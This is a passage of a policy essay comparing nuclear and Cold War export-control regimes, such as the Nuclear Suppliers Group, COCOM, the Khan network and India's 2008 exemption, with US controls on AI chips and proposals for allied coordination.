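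Most states had already agreed to such inspections by joining the NPT, so they could buy reactors and fuel without further concessions. The condition mainly affected India, Pakistan and Israel, which had stayed out of the treaty. India would have had to give up its nuclear weapons to qualify. It chose to do without most foreign supplies, and by 2008 its reactors were running at about half capacity because of a uranium shortage. Its second round of nuclear tests came 24 years after the first, but the delay had political causes as well as the supply restrictions.

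The group never had a monopoly as tight as the one on advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper comparing models for governing AI, notes that each dual-use item the group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

### The Khan network

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges. He copied the centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, along with his knowledge of Urenco's suppliers. Pakistan then bought many of the parts from companies in Europe. The early control lists concentrated on complete nuclear equipment, so a buyer could order valves, pumps or electrical converters separately and give an innocent reason for each.

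From the late 1980s Khan and his associates used the same methods to sell to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They arranged for Scomi Precision Engineering, a company in Malaysia, to make centrifuge parts. Malaysia was not in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The company's owners denied wrongdoing. Engineers and workshops in Switzerland, Germany, Turkey and South Africa, all members of the group by then, also took part. The goods for Libya went through Dubai. In October 2003 American and allied officials diverted a ship to Italy and found Malaysian-made centrifuge parts on board. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

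A national licensing office that looked at any single order would have seen an ordinary industrial part going to a trading company. Intelligence work, not the licensing system, brought down the network, much as an informant or Pentagon analysts had uncovered the Toshiba sales. The controls still slowed the work. Pakistan needed years of purchases to build centrifuges from stolen designs, and Libya bought parts for thousands of centrifuges but got no further than small test installations.

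### India's exemption in 2008

In July 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to resume civil nuclear trade. India would separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to IAEA inspection, continue its pause on nuclear testing, and align its export controls with those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It did not have to join the NPT, and it could keep making material for weapons at sites not open to inspection.

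India did not meet the Nuclear Suppliers Group's condition for supply, so all 45 of its members at the time had to agree to an exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that held out, but the group consented in September 2008 after heavy American pressure. India, whose nuclear test had prompted the group's formation, could then buy uranium and reactors from member states while keeping its weapons.

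Supporters could say that India had never passed on nuclear technology as Khan had, and that the deal put more Indian reactors under inspection than 34 years of refusal had. But the deal also suggested to other states that a large country with good relations with Washington might get the benefits without meeting the condition. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. China went ahead with two more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that it had promised them before joining the group in 2004.

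*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a wider complaint that a "club" of advanced states risks dividing the world into haves and have-nots. The nuclear group had a better answer to this than COCOM did, because its terms were public and most countries could meet them, but the exemption weakened that answer.

### One government's rule beside the agreed ones

| | COCOM | Nuclear Suppliers Group | 2025 AI diffusion rule |
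|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the terms | Up to 17 governments, unanimously | Now 48 governments, by consensus | BIS |
| Force of the terms | Each member's own law | Each member's own law | US law, including for chips made abroad |
| Whom they restricted | Communist states | States without full inspection, except India | Tier 2 by quantity, Tier 3 by presumed denial |
| How an outsider could get more | An exception that all members approved | Accept full inspection | A government arrangement or validated end user status |
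| How long they lasted | 45 years | Since the 1970s | Announced and abandoned within four months |

The 2025 rule did not need the consent of the Netherlands, Japan or Taiwan, because the foreign direct product rule applied US law to chips that their companies helped to make. The pipeline dispute shows that such a claim of jurisdiction can fail when allied governments tell their companies to disobey. Washington's position is stronger with chips. Lind and Mastanduno quote the analyst Emily Kilcrease as saying that virtually no chip can be made anywhere without American tools or design software, so a company that disobeys risks losing supplies it needs to operate. Enforcement still depends partly on allies. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* finds that they often have nothing equivalent to the foreign direct product rule or the Entity List, but can generally control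 advanced chips under their own laws. It therefore treats their willingness to do so and their enforcement staff as equally important.

COCOM aimed its limits at an adversary, while the 2025 rule set quotas for friendly countries such as Poland and India. But Washington's reexport rules had also burdened friendly buyers throughout the Cold War, so the difference is smaller than it looks. The 1987 panel found those rules increasingly "corrosive" to relations with allies. It recommended removing controls on trade among cooperating countries, partly because the many applications from friendly countries left officials less time for the dangerous ones. The diffusion rule's exceptions would have spared BIS many applications, but officials would still have had to spend time on a large order from Poland.

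Neither older group had to control anything quite like model weights. COCOM could not keep eight machine tools, four of them heavier than a loaded airliner, out of Leningrad, and weights are far easier to move and copy. The nearest nuclear comparison is Khan's stolen drawings. They were also easy to copy, but they were of little use without precision parts, just as stolen weights are of little use without chips to run them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about published weights, comparing them to encryption rather than centrifuges and arguing that governments should control the hardware.

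According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the closest precedent for agreed controls on software came in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to its control list. The arrangement replaced COCOM in 1996 and has 42 participating countries, including Russia. The entry was meant for hacking tools, but security researchers feared they would need licences to share information about flaws. BIS proposed a version in 2015, withdrew it after they objected, and did not adopt a revised one until 2021.

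### Proposals for a joint arrangement

Several analysts want something like COCOM for AI. Bhandari (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, explored how a new regime based on COCOM could help American allies and technology companies find common ground on the chip controls. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein called for "CoCom's daughter", a group of technologically advanced democracies that would coordinate controls on Russia, China and other authoritarian states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium" and cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group as an example of states coordinating controls on dangerous materials.

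Company leaders have made similar proposals. According to ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked at a closed lunch during a G7 summit for a trade framework for chips and critical components that would exclude China, and for "structured access" to the strongest models. The framework would probably also serve Anthropic's commercial interests.

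These proposals leave open what countries outside the group would get. *The Open-Weight Paradox* comes closest to an answer, proposing negotiations on international oversight of computing power, with routine checks modelled on the IAEA's and closer scrutiny when something looks wrong. It also suggests looser controls for chip makers that build in certified safety features, and funding to install such chips in developing countries. A buyer in Kenya would then have a condition to meet, as a buyer of reactor fuel does. This would work only if the chips could report reliably on their own use, and if Kenya trusted whoever received the reports.

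Members also need an incentive. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States must offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies. The problem was milder under COCOM, when the Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10 percent of members' trade. China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

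*US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, by the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, describes a looser, American-led group that already exists to secure supply chains for minerals, chips and data centres. The consultancy expects members to benefit from advanced chips and to use export controls among other tools. But this is a forecast about a group concerned mainly with its members' own supplies, not an agreed policy on who else may buy chips.

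### The case for acting alone

A government acting alone does not have to wait for the least willing member of a supplier group. Anthropic has argued that chip controls will have their greatest effect only if the US government applies them immediately, while Chinese chips are still inferior. Requiring consensus can also give a veto to a state that the controls target. Russia has obstructed updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, and no chip control aimed at Russia could pass there.

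Nuclear trade allows a direct comparison between a supplier acting alone and suppliers acting together. In 1978 Congress made full inspection of a buyer's nuclear facilities a condition of American nuclear exports, fourteen years before the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition. The new law ended American fuel supplies to India's Tarapur power station, but France took over in the early 1980s, and India kept its reactors running in the years before the other suppliers adopted the condition.

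COCOM's members faced the same problem. Wrubel counts 214 categories on the American control list, of which only 124 matched COCOM's. In the panel's survey of American exporters, 38 percent said that existing customers had told them they preferred foreign suppliers to avoid US controls. In 2025 no foreign supplier could replace Nvidia on a large scale, so the United States would have lost fewer customers by acting alone than it did in the 1980s, at least until Chinese production grew.

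Even with chips, acting before its allies has had drawbacks for the United States. Washington announced its controls on chip-making equipment in October 2022, and the Dutch and Japanese governments followed in 2023. Lind and Mastanduno report that Chinese firms used such gaps to stockpile machines. A former Biden official told them that the Netherlands had agreed only "under significant duress".

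They still advise against a formal successor to COCOM, which in their view would force countries such as South Korea to choose openly between the United States and China. Some might refuse to join, and Washington would then have to threaten its own allies with sanctions. They prefer a short list of clearly military technologies and quiet negotiation. That advice suits controls on China better than a plan to ration chips worldwide, which would need the cooperation of many more governments.

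A policy that needs other governments' agreement is harder to adopt but also harder to drop. Washington needed three years and much diplomatic effort to persuade 44 other governments to grant India one exemption. The Commerce Department abandoned the diffusion rule with a press release. As *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes, the withdrawal left the underlying legal powers intact, so a later administration could write another rule just as quickly. Poland and India would have little reason to expect the new rule to last longer.
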